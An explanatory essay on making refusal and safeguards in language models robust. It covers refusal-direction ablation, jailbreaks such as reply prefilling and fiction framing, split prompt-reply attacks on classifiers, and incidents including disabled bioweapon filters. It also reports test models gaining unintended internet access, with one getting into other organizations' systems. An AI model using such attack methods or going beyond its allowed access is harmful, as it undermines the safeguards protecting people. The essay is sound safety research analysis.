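The evidence for redundancy comes from a different experiment, on Llama3-8B. Coalson and Hong compared their method with a variant that suppressed only the newest direction in each round, so the model could still use the earlier ones. Both methods produced ten directions.

First they strengthened each direction in turn while the model processed harmless requests. In the model trained with the full method, five of the ten directions brought the share of requests it answered below 80 per cent, and three of those brought it below 10 per cent. In the variant, five directions also brought the share below 80 per cent, but only one brought it below 10 per cent. By this test, both models had several mechanisms that could cause refusal.

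Then they suppressed the first direction alone, then the first two, and so on up to all ten. In the variant, the attack success rate climbed steadily from zero to 97 per cent. In the model trained with the full method, it was only 1 per cent with all ten suppressed.

The two tests give different results because strengthening a direction shows only that it can trigger a refusal in an otherwise intact model. Several directions can each do this and still depend on a shared component. If the variant's directions had been full backups for one another, attack success would have stayed near zero until the last one was removed. Instead, it rose with each removal, so the remaining directions could not make up for the loss.

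A model that refuses without any of the ten directions must be refusing by some other means, which nobody has identified. The tenth round of training also suppresses all ten, so the 1 per cent figure measures how well that training carries over to new prompts. It does not show that each direction could produce refusal alone. Testing that would require disabling all the refusal mechanisms but one, as in the test for obligate dependence.

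In a separate experiment, closer to what an attacker would do, Coalson and Hong estimated a refusal direction by each of two standard methods and suppressed it. This attack succeeded at most 1.5 per cent of the time on three of their retrained models. On Llama3-8B, it succeeded 0 per cent of the time with one method and 17 per cent with the other. When they ran the same test on DeepRefusal with Llama3-8B, the attack succeeded 16 and 37.5 per cent of the time, far above the 0.2 per cent DeepRefusal's developers had measured.

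The count of ten directions also overstates the redundancy. On harmful prompts, the first five directions in Llama3-8B were clearly active, but the last five were almost inactive. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds push refusal into forms that a single direction cannot capture. Their rule also accepts a new direction that differs only very slightly from a mixture of the earlier ones. The removal experiment is therefore much better evidence of redundancy than the number of directions.

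### Where the retrained models still fail

One jailbreak, which disguises a request by reordering its words, still succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time on Gemma2-9B, down from 82 per cent, but LAT and DeepRefusal both cut its success rate to zero.

The retrained Llama3-8B did worse against attacks in which someone supplies the opening of the model's reply. These succeeded between 83.5 and 87.5 per cent of the time, although the same model kept refusing without its ten directions. On three of the other models, the rate was 5.5 per cent or less. Perhaps Llama3-8B's mechanisms all act mainly at the start of a reply, so one attack can bypass them all. DeepRefusal, which trains on bad starts, cut the success rate of a similar attack on Llama3-8B to 0.4 per cent in its developers' tests.

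The table shows that honest users got fewer answers. Llama2-7B went from answering 72 per cent of the alarming but harmless prompts to 46 per cent, and Gemma2-9B from 100 to 76. On a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, the comparison with DeepRefusal was mixed. DeepRefusal had the lower attack success rate (0.7 against 1.9 per cent), but its version answered only 38 per cent of the harmless prompts, while Coalson and Hong's answered all of them.

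Coalson and Hong did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they say such models may refuse through different mechanisms. These results also provide little evidence about harmful fine-tuning, which DeepRefusal's developers explicitly leave out. A model that keeps refusing when someone suppresses a few directions may still lose every mechanism at once when someone retrains all its weights.

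### Dropping parts at random

Huang and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy for models that concentrate refusal in a few attention heads. During safety training, their method switches off each head with probability one-half and scales up the rest to compensate. It does this for the 256 harmful requests they used and leaves every head on for harmless ones.

Before the training, four versions of an automated jailbreak succeeded between 38 and 100 per cent of the time. Afterwards, none succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time on Llama-2, Llama-3 or Qwen. On Qwen-2, one attack still succeeded 21 per cent of the time and another 8 per cent. Scores on general tests mostly changed by a point or two, and the models wrongly refused harmless requests about as often as before. When Huang and colleagues repeated their ablations, harmful replies increased much more gradually as they disabled more heads.

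Random dropping puts less pressure on the model than targeted suppression does. If refusal depends on eight heads and each is randomly dropped half the time, all eight are missing in only one pass out of 256, so the model can do well in training by learning to refuse with only a few of them. Random dropping should therefore help against an attacker who weakens some of the important heads, but it is less likely to produce a second mechanism that works when all eight are gone.

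Two later methods combine the targeted approach with spreading refusal over many neurons. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) switch off the 8,000 neurons that contribute most to refusal throughout training, and randomly drop some of the remaining activity. On Qwen2.5-7B, their strongest attack on refusal neurons succeeded on 279 of 313 harmful prompts before training and on nine afterwards. When they left out the targeted switching-off, the random dropping or both, it succeeded on 21 to 38. Most of the improvement therefore came from further safety training of any kind, and a smaller part from forcing the model to spread refusal out.

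*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) searches again for the current safety neurons every 200 training steps and suppresses those it finds. An attack that removes safety neurons succeeded 89 per cent of the time on an undefended Llama model and 4 per cent of the time on the defended one. When the defence chose the neurons only once, the attack succeeded 29 per cent of the time. This fits Coalson and Hong's experience that refusal can become concentrated in a new small set of components unless the search is repeated during training.

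### When removing refusal costs ability

Redundancy may also make it harder to remove a model's safety without damaging its general abilities, which is the effect self-destructing models are designed to produce. Coalson and Hong disabled increasing numbers of neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones, and measured both attack success and accuracy on general tests. In three of four original models, attack success reached at least 85 per cent while accuracy fell by less than 8 per cent. In the retrained models, accuracy had to fall by about 19 per cent before attack success first passed 85 per cent. In the retrained Llama3-8B, attack success had reached only 78 per cent when accuracy was down by nearly a quarter.

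A plausible explanation is that when a refusal mechanism is spread more widely, an attacker has to disable more neurons, including more that the model also uses for ordinary tasks. That would be a mild, unintended form of host dependence.

This result calls for caution because Coalson and Hong, like Wei and colleagues, used a scoring rule that counts nonsense as a successful attack, which may inflate the figures for badly damaged models. They also tried only one method of choosing neurons, and a better one might separate refusal from ability more cleanly. The loss of ability results from this method of attack and need not follow from the loss of refusal.

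The attack on neurons in *No Single Neuron of Failure* barely changed the model's ability. The defended Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.7 on school mathematics before the attack and 81.8 after. This doesn't contradict Coalson and Hong, because the defended model still refused nearly everything. The experiment therefore didn't measure how much ability the model would have lost if the attack had ended refusal.

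### Whether shared training allows independence

Two safety mechanisms can each work when the other is disabled and still fail on the same requests. Ablation tests whether each works without the other. Multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often both fail requires the failures to be statistically independent. If the failures share a common cause, several mechanisms can provide little more protection than one.

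Coalson and Hong's ten rounds all use the same harmful requests, with refusals that the original model wrote. Jailbreaks weakened all five active directions in Llama3-8B by 10 to 58 per cent, as one would expect if the resulting mechanisms shared a weakness. Coalson and Hong emphasize that no attack suppressed all five completely, which may well be why the model still refused. But because the directions weakened together, their failures are unlikely to be statistically independent.

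Some failures occur before any refusal mechanism can act. Coalson and Hong found that when a jailbreak presented a harmful request as fiction and got past the retrained models, the model had not recognized the harm. Several ways to refuse don't help if they all depend on the same judgment about the request. ReFAT's remaining failures suggest a similar gap. They often involved prompts that led the model to answer in a language other than English or in very informal English. These prompts were unlike the instructions its developers had used to estimate the refusal direction.

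The best evidence that redundant components can share a weakness comes from an attack their training did not target. *No Single Neuron of Failure* spread refusal across thousands of neurons, then tested the models by suppressing the refusal direction. On Llama-3.2-3B, the attack succeeded on 17 of 313 prompts, down from 133 before the training. On Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded on 289, hardly fewer than the original 299. If thousands of neurons all contribute to one direction, that direction is still a single point of failure even though each neuron is replaceable.

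*NeuronGuard* offers a mathematical guarantee, but Gao and colleagues assume that an attacker can exploit each exposed safety neuron independently, with a fixed probability, and that exploiting any one is enough, as in a series system. If that probability is 0.1, an attacker has a 65 per cent chance of success against ten exposed neurons and a 41 per cent chance against five, so the guarantee comes from exposing fewer neurons. If the neurons backed one another up, the attacker would have to defeat all of them, and adding more neurons would make the attack harder. The training is meant to create this second arrangement, but the proof describes the first.

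Neither of these later groups tested Coalson and Hong's models. To test independence directly, researchers could leave one refusal mechanism working at a time, record which harmful requests each one misses, and compare the overlap with what would be expected by chance, as Yang did for the judges that check an agent's actions. Training each mechanism on different harmful requests, in different languages and styles, might reduce the overlap but could not remove it entirely, because all the mechanisms in one model rely on the same earlier layers to interpret the user's request.

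## Keeping safety components separate and replaceable

Engineers can take out a classifier that screens a model's replies from outside, improve it and put it back while the model keeps running. They cannot do this with a refusal mechanism inside the model, because it shares most of the model's machinery. The argument for building complicated things out of separable parts is much older than language models, and it is mainly that such things are easier to repair.

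### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and whenever a watchmaker stops to answer, his unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on that watch. Hora joins parts into stable subassemblies of ten, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses only the assembly he is working on. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies: 100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself.

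Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call at each step. A piece that needs *n* uninterrupted steps then takes an average of

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

steps to finish, including the wasted ones. For ten steps the average is 10.6, so Hora needs about 1,170 steps for a whole watch. For 1,000 steps it is about 2.3 million. At one step a minute, Hora finishes a watch in 20 hours of work and Tempus in more than four years.

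Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. Simon estimated 4,000 because his rough calculation counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts at a subassembly, when the average is about 9.6.

The advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of a call is one in a thousand, Hora is only about one and a half times as fast. If nobody calls, Tempus is faster, taking 1,000 steps against Hora's 1,110, because Hora also has to join the subassemblies. Separability adds a fixed amount of work, which is worthwhile when something keeps forcing people to redo what they have done.

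When an AI developer's only protection against jailbreaks is in the model's weights, the developer may have to retrain and retest the whole model after each new jailbreak. A developer with a separate classifier can retrain that instead.

But the story is about how watches are built, not how they run. Separable components can still all be necessary for the whole to work. If one subassembly in Hora's finished watch breaks, the watch stops, just as Tempus's would.

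### Weak links between parts

Few systems separate into parts as cleanly as Hora's watches. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the links between its subsystems are weak compared with the links inside them, but not negligible.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their average temperature, so nobody needs to track individual cubicles.

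Testing a safety component alone is informative if the component's links to everything else are weak, and it is more informative about next week than about next year. An engineer can measure how many of last month's harmful requests a classifier catches. Over a longer period, users change their requests in response to what the classifier blocks, and the developer changes the model behind it, so the measurement gradually stops applying.

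### Safety devices that cause accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow singled out two properties of dangerous technologies. Interactive complexity means components affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means trouble in one component spreads quickly to others, leaving little time to intervene and few ways to substitute something else. He argued that a system with both properties, such as a nuclear power plant, will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are.

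Separable components help with both. Clear boundaries reduce the number of hidden interactions, and engineers have some slack when they can take a part out of service.

Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents, because each one is another component that can interact with the rest of the system. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal added as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Stacking safeguards around a chatbot has caused nothing as serious, but the two safeguards that jointly caused extra refusals in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack are a mild example of the same problem.

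### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed figures on one set of separable safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. A model without refusal training writes example requests and replies of both kinds, and the researchers train two classifiers on them. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. After each token (a word or part of a word) of the reply, the output classifier estimates whether the full reply will be harmful, and stops it if the score gets too high.

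To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, leaving the model alone.

The researchers invited 405 people to break an early version guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, however, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty program against this first generation of classifiers.

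One report seemed to have succeeded, but the fault was in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

Because the parts are separable, it was easy to measure what each one added, without the careful controls that researchers use when they ablate attention heads. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14 per cent of the time against the model's refusal training alone, 2 per cent with an input classifier added, and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers.

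Full success on all ten questions may also be more than is needed to judge the protection. Sharma and colleagues point out that a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker needs help with each one. They assume a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step, the highest rate any participant achieved. If every step requires a detailed answer, the attacker's chance of completing ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The attacker's project is a series system, which here favors the defender. The figure depends on the steps being independent and equally hard, which real steps are not.

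The early version refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. With better training and the same constitution, the researchers cut this to about 1.7 per cent. A version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. This version blocked 95 per cent of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14 per cent.

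### Good parts that combine badly

Separating the two classifiers created a weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the prompt and the reply each look harmless alone but are harmful together. Improving either classifier would have been of limited help, because the harm lay in the link between the two texts. In Simon's terms, a prompt and its reply are cubicles in the same room, but the designers had separated them with a thick wall.

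Disguising a request in this way also makes the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one such attack and 49 per cent under another. Because the drop varied between the two attacks, attackers may be able to find a disguise that worsens the answers less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks each reply together with its prompt. They then tried two ways to reduce the computation this takes. In a two-stage cascade, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to a larger classifier. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that turns the guarded model's internal activity into a harmfulness score. The model has already computed this activity to reply, so the probe adds almost no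 computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights would need about one twenty-thousandth of the computation of a separate classifier with 4 billion.

They hired people to attack each design and counted a jailbreak as serious if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Production requests refused (per cent) |
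|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The final system clearly saves compute. Anthropic estimates that it uses roughly 1 per cent of the compute needed to run the model.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of jailbreaks are small. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the older pair, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. Across the three newer designs, which all read prompt and reply together, people found eight serious jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. That is better evidence, although the questions and payments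 changed during testing. Experts outside the paid program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody had found one for the final system when the paper came out.

How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 comes from the 2025 paper's sample. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older pair refused 0.073 per cent of requests, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused fewer requests than the final system.

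The cascade also brings back joint necessity, because the screening needs both parts to work, even though engineers can replace either without touching the other. The larger classifier receives only what the probe passes on, so it can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe misses. To reduce such misses, Anthropic lets the probe raise many false alarms. The probe passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, roughly a hundred times as much as the system finally refuses.

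### Changing a safeguard in weeks

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how a replaceable safety component can help a developer. The model came with classifiers that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a less capable model. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, and on June 12 the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

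The August update, by contrast, made the biology safeguards less restrictive. At launch, Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones, so that it could release the model sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model.

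Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the early restrictions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Separable safeguards also let a company offer one model to different groups with different restrictions. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, from September, describes the same arrangement. Without separable safeguards, Anthropic would have had to train two models or give everyone the same restrictions.

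All these figures come from Anthropic, and the 99 per cent applies to a single technique. A fast repair also helps only after someone reports the vulnerability. Still, the company probably could not have moved the boundary twice in two months if refusal training had been its only safeguard.

### Adapters attached to the model

A separate classifier has to interpret a conversation from scratch, although the guarded model has already interpreted it. A safety adapter avoids this duplication because it is a small network that takes the model's internal activity as input. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can retrain or remove it.

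*Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) uses some adapters as classifiers and others to change the model's replies. The researchers evaluated the classifier adapters against two kinds of separate classifier, one as large as the guarded model and one as small as the adapter. The other adapters change replies only when the conversation is relevant to safety, so a user who asks for a recipe gets the original model's reply, with no loss of quality from safety training.

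An adapter and Anthropic's probe are both less separable than an outside classifier, because each works only with the model whose activity it reads. If Anthropic replaces Claude Sonnet 4.5 with another model, it can keep the outside classifier but has to train a new probe. The underlying models still work without the adapter or the probe.

That one-way dependence is the most serious objection to these designs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the adapter, just as they can leave out an outside classifier, so a separable safeguard adds almost no protection to an open-weight model. Training safety into the weights has not kept it there either, as the attacks on self-destructing models showed, but the weakness of that alternative does not make a separable safeguard any harder to remove.

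### A removable part for dangerous knowledge

A developer can address the objection by making the dangerous knowledge separable instead of the safety component. If a model's knowledge of virology sits in a known part of the network, the developer can delete that part before releasing the weights, so there is no safety component for an attacker to remove.

Ordinary training doesn't produce such a part. When researchers looked for a distinct safety region inside finished models, they mostly found that it overlapped with the regions supporting general ability, and there is no reason to expect dangerous knowledge to be easier to separate. *Gradient Routing* (2024) therefore creates the separation during training, by letting chosen text update only the weights in a region set aside in advance.

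In a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed what the model learned from 20 virology-related words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. They removed those neurons, then retrained the model on some virology text to check that the knowledge was gone and not just suppressed. Its error at predicting biology text was still 0.182 higher than before, compared with 0.032 for general educational text. Routing just those 20 words and fragments had concentrated much of the related knowledge in the removed neurons.

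These effects are modest. If the error is in the usual logarithmic units, the model's perplexity rose by about 20 per cent on biology and 3 per cent on everything else. A model that predicts biology text somewhat worse may still contain a lot of biological knowledge.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces selective gradient masking, an improvement on the method, and compares it with filtering dangerous text out of the training data. The researchers tried a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. For any given loss of general ability, selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter.

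Nobody can label a huge body of text perfectly, and selective gradient masking handles labeling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it in the usual way. With selective gradient masking, the missed article still mostly changes the region of the model set aside for biology, apparently because the model already handles that subject there. Deleting the region then removes much of what the model learned from the mislabeled article too.

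The developer can keep a full copy for vetted biologists and release the reduced one, much as Anthropic does with Mythos and Fable, but with the difference built into the weights. The developer has to decide what counts as dangerous before the main training begins, and if that decision turns out to be wrong, it has to train the model again. It also can't test the region alone, because the region does nothing outside the network.

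Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has suggested applying the same idea to behavior. Developers might train a model to misbehave in limited ways, so that specific parts of it become responsible for the misbehavior, and then remove those parts. This would work only if the model doesn't need those parts for anything else, and if the misbehavior that matters in practice uses the same parts.

### Building the whole system from small modules

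Some people who take Perrow's argument seriously want to go further and build AI systems from small specialized modules. The system would load only the modules a task needs and unload them afterwards, so no single program would have every dangerous ability at once. Engineers could test a chemistry module more strictly than one that writes poems, and handovers between modules would be natural points to check for problems or pause for human review.

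Some evidence suggests that trained networks can be separated into working parts. Using a method called Model Disassembling and Assembling, researchers extracted the parts of an image classifier that recognize particular categories. Each part usually did its own task at least as well as the original network, but performance sometimes dropped when the researchers combined many parts.

Sorting pictures into categories is a favorable case, though, because recognizing a truck hardly depends on recognizing a frog. Planning a laboratory experiment may require chemistry, arithmetic, knowledge of suppliers and judgment about what could go wrong, all at once. If the links between modules have to be as strong as the links within them, the system isn't nearly decomposable, and testing each module separately is a poor way to judge the whole. A chemistry module and a planning module might each be harmless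 alone but together produce a harmful plan that neither could produce by itself.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five components with three versions each can make 243 different systems. This is less of a problem for safeguards around one model, because the operator runs one combination at a time and can test a new classifier with the other components in place. A system that chooses its modules for each request has no fixed combination to test.

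### Separable but not independent

Two safeguards are separable if engineers can work on one without disabling the other. They are independent if one is no more likely to fail when the other does. Either property can exist without the other, although people often talk as if separating safeguards made them independent.

The classifiers in Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming experiment were fully separable, but the researchers made them by fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. If Sonnet misunderstands some kind of disguised request, a classifier built from it may well misunderstand it too, which would be a common-cause failure. The input classifier cannot have shared all of Sonnet's weaknesses, because adding it cut the attack success rate from 14 to 2 per cent. It is unknown how much better a classifier built from an unrelated model would have done.

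The probe in the 2026 system is closer to the opposite case, since it is the less separable component and has to be retrained whenever the model changes. Yet when Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers' scores on the same jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with an outside classifier's than two outside classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with an outside classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two outside classifiers, although all of them were trained on the same kind of examples.

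A designer who wants safety layers to fail at different times should therefore consider how each layer makes its decisions, as well as whether it is cleanly separated from the others. Yang's fixed rules, for example, added more to a language-model judge than a second judge did.

The probe may be less independent of the model. It reads the model's internal activity, so when a jailbreak works because the model has not recognized a request as harmful, the probe may have little to detect. Coalson and Hong found failures of this kind when requests were framed as fiction. Cunningham and colleagues measured the probe's agreement with other classifiers, but not how often it misses harmful requests that the model also fails to refuse.

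## Shutting the system down when any safety component fails

An operator who can take out a classifier without stopping the model can also lose one without noticing. A system that halts when any safety component fails gives up this convenience on purpose. Users complain within minutes, and someone repairs the fault. This is probably the best reason to want safety components that stand or fall together, and it depends on four claims:

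1. People often fail to notice the loss of a single safety component.
2. An unnoticed loss does more harm than a halt.
3. Engineers can make the halt reliable.
4. A stopped system is safe.

### Eleven months without a filter

There is good evidence for the first claim. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to models through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so anyone reviewing the logs had nothing to find.

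Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it introduced in 2025, lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate layers. In this case, one setting disabled both, so this was a common-cause failure.

The gap seems to have done little harm. Anthropic had a model search everything people had typed during the period, which flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

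Anthropic had already missed a different kind of loss, the loss of a restriction. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes security tests in which a configuration error connected models to the open internet, although the test instructions said they had no access. In one test, in January 2026, a model got into other organizations' systems, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) puts the number of test runs with unintended access at 141,006. When a system loses a restriction, its ordinary work continues as before or gets easier, so the people using it have no reason to report a fault.

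It is less clear that a rule to halt on failure would have caught either problem. The classifiers had not crashed, and a classifier that receives no traffic doesn't report an error. A stricter rule would release a reply only after the classifier approves it, so a missing approval would stop the reply whatever the reason. Even then, whoever created the internal setting might have exempted the same traffic from the new rule.

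### What an unnoticed loss costs

Suppose a safety component fails, and halting the system until someone repairs it costs *C*. Continuing without the component adds a probability *p* of some harm that costs *H*. The average cost of continuing is *p* × *H*, so halting is cheaper when

*p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose an hour's outage of a chatbot costs $50,000 and the harm would cost $100 million (both figures are invented). The break-even probability of harm in that hour is 1 in 2,000. If the chatbot answers 200,000 requests an hour, halting it is worthwhile when more than one in 400 million requests would cause the harm without the missing component.

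If the added risk is only 1 in 100,000 per hour, continuing for an hour costs $1,000 on average and halting costs 50 times as much. But this comparison assumes that someone repairs the component within the hour. If nobody notices the failure for eleven months, or about 8,000 hours, the chance of harm grows to about 8 per cent and the average cost rises to nearly $8 million.

So in this example the second claim holds because the loss goes unnoticed, and an alarm that brought an engineer within the hour would be less disruptive than a halt. The Next Web describes another incident that fits this explanation. A few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which ran without its blocking biological classifiers. The model was exposed for about two weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

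This weakens the case for halting, because a device that can detect a failure and stop the system could send an alarm instead. But people can't ignore a halt as easily as an alarm, at least if restarting takes some effort.

### The Therac-25

An interlock prevents a machine from acting unless some condition holds. For example, 1974 cars had one that kept them from starting until the driver buckled up. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a machine whose manufacturer replaced many of its interlocks with software.

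The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode used a beam current about 100 times as strong as the electron mode's. A target in the beam's path produced the X-rays, and a filter spread them out. Firing the strong beam without those parts would give the patient a massive overdose. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, guarded against this with mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25.

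Eleven Therac-25s went into use, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the mistake within eight seconds, too fast for the software to register the change. The machine fired, shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. She pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. He died of complications five months later.

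The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped on a Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. A physicist there traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The error was only a nuisance on that machine because its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. This is close to a controlled comparison, since both machines had the same error but only the Therac-20 had independent protection.

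The comparison supports having a protective device that can stop the machine without depending on the component it guards. Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, since the software then becomes a single point of failure. In a later article, *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson adds that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. That takes away much of their independence.

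But the Therac-25 did halt during the accidents, so they do not show that halting is enough. The intense beam overwhelmed its radiation sensors, which gave a low reading, so the screen showed an underdose. Most halts were also easy to dismiss. After a "pause", the operator could restart treatment with a single key, up to five times in a row. One clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to them. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, an operator pressed the key four times, seeing "no dose" each time, while the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

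After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator told AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions require a full reset. AECL instead reduced the number of allowed restarts from five to three, and the Tyler accidents followed within months. AECL's final repairs made operators re-enter every setting after a fault in the dose measurement. They also added a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single abnormal pulse, independently of the software.

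Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on any one cause. They also fault AECL for not following up reports of injuries, for poor software engineering and for unrealistic risk estimates. AECL's safety analysis had put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, with no justification. The break-even formula doesn't help anyone who believes such a figure, because it would then favor continuing in almost any circumstances.

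### Halting before the damage is done

The Therac-25 needed three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds, before it cut off the beam. By then the patient had already received the overdose. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) sets a stricter standard, defining a fail-stop processor as one that halts in response to any internal failure before the effects become visible outside it.

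Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) sets out three requirements for such a processor:

- It halts instead of passing on an erroneous result.
- Other processors can tell that it has halted.
- Part of its stored data survives, and the other processors can read it.

The last two let another processor take over the work.

Real processors don't behave this way, so Schneider builds an approximation from several ordinary ones. To tolerate one failure, two processors run the same program and three others each keep a copy of the stored data. When the program writes a result, the storage processors compare the requests from its two copies. If the requests differ, or one is missing, the storage processors reject the result and signal the program to halt. To tolerate *k* failures, the design needs *k* + 1 copies of the program and 2*k* + 1 copies of the data, so tolerating two failures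 takes three copies of the program and five of the data.

No finite amount of hardware can make this perfect, because enough failures could disable all the parts that detect errors. The third claim is therefore true only up to a stated number of failures.

The method also catches only some kinds of failure. It detects a processor that runs the program incorrectly, but if the program is wrong, every copy may make the same mistake and the results will agree. An AI service can halt reliably when a classifier crashes, takes too long or returns no verdict. Making the service halt is much harder when the classifier runs normally but has become less accurate because users have started asking for things in new ways.

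The National Academies describe a similar difficulty with systems that operate only in the conditions they were designed for. A self-driving car might be limited to freeways in daylight and good weather, but the component that checks for fog may itself rely on machine learning and make mistakes. Detecting unfamiliar objects is also unreliable, because a network learns only the features it needed in training, and a new object may differ from familiar ones in other features.

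Operators can still test for some of these losses directly. They could regularly send a classifier harmful requests it should block, and stop the service if one gets through. Even one such test a day, sent through the contractors' platforms, would probably have exposed Anthropic's gap in the first week.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a radiation machine delays a patient's treatment, but stopping an aircraft's flight-control computer in mid-air may cause a crash. In the aircraft's case, *C* is almost as large as *H*, so the break-even probability is close to 1. Continuing is therefore nearly always better, which makes the fourth claim false for such systems.

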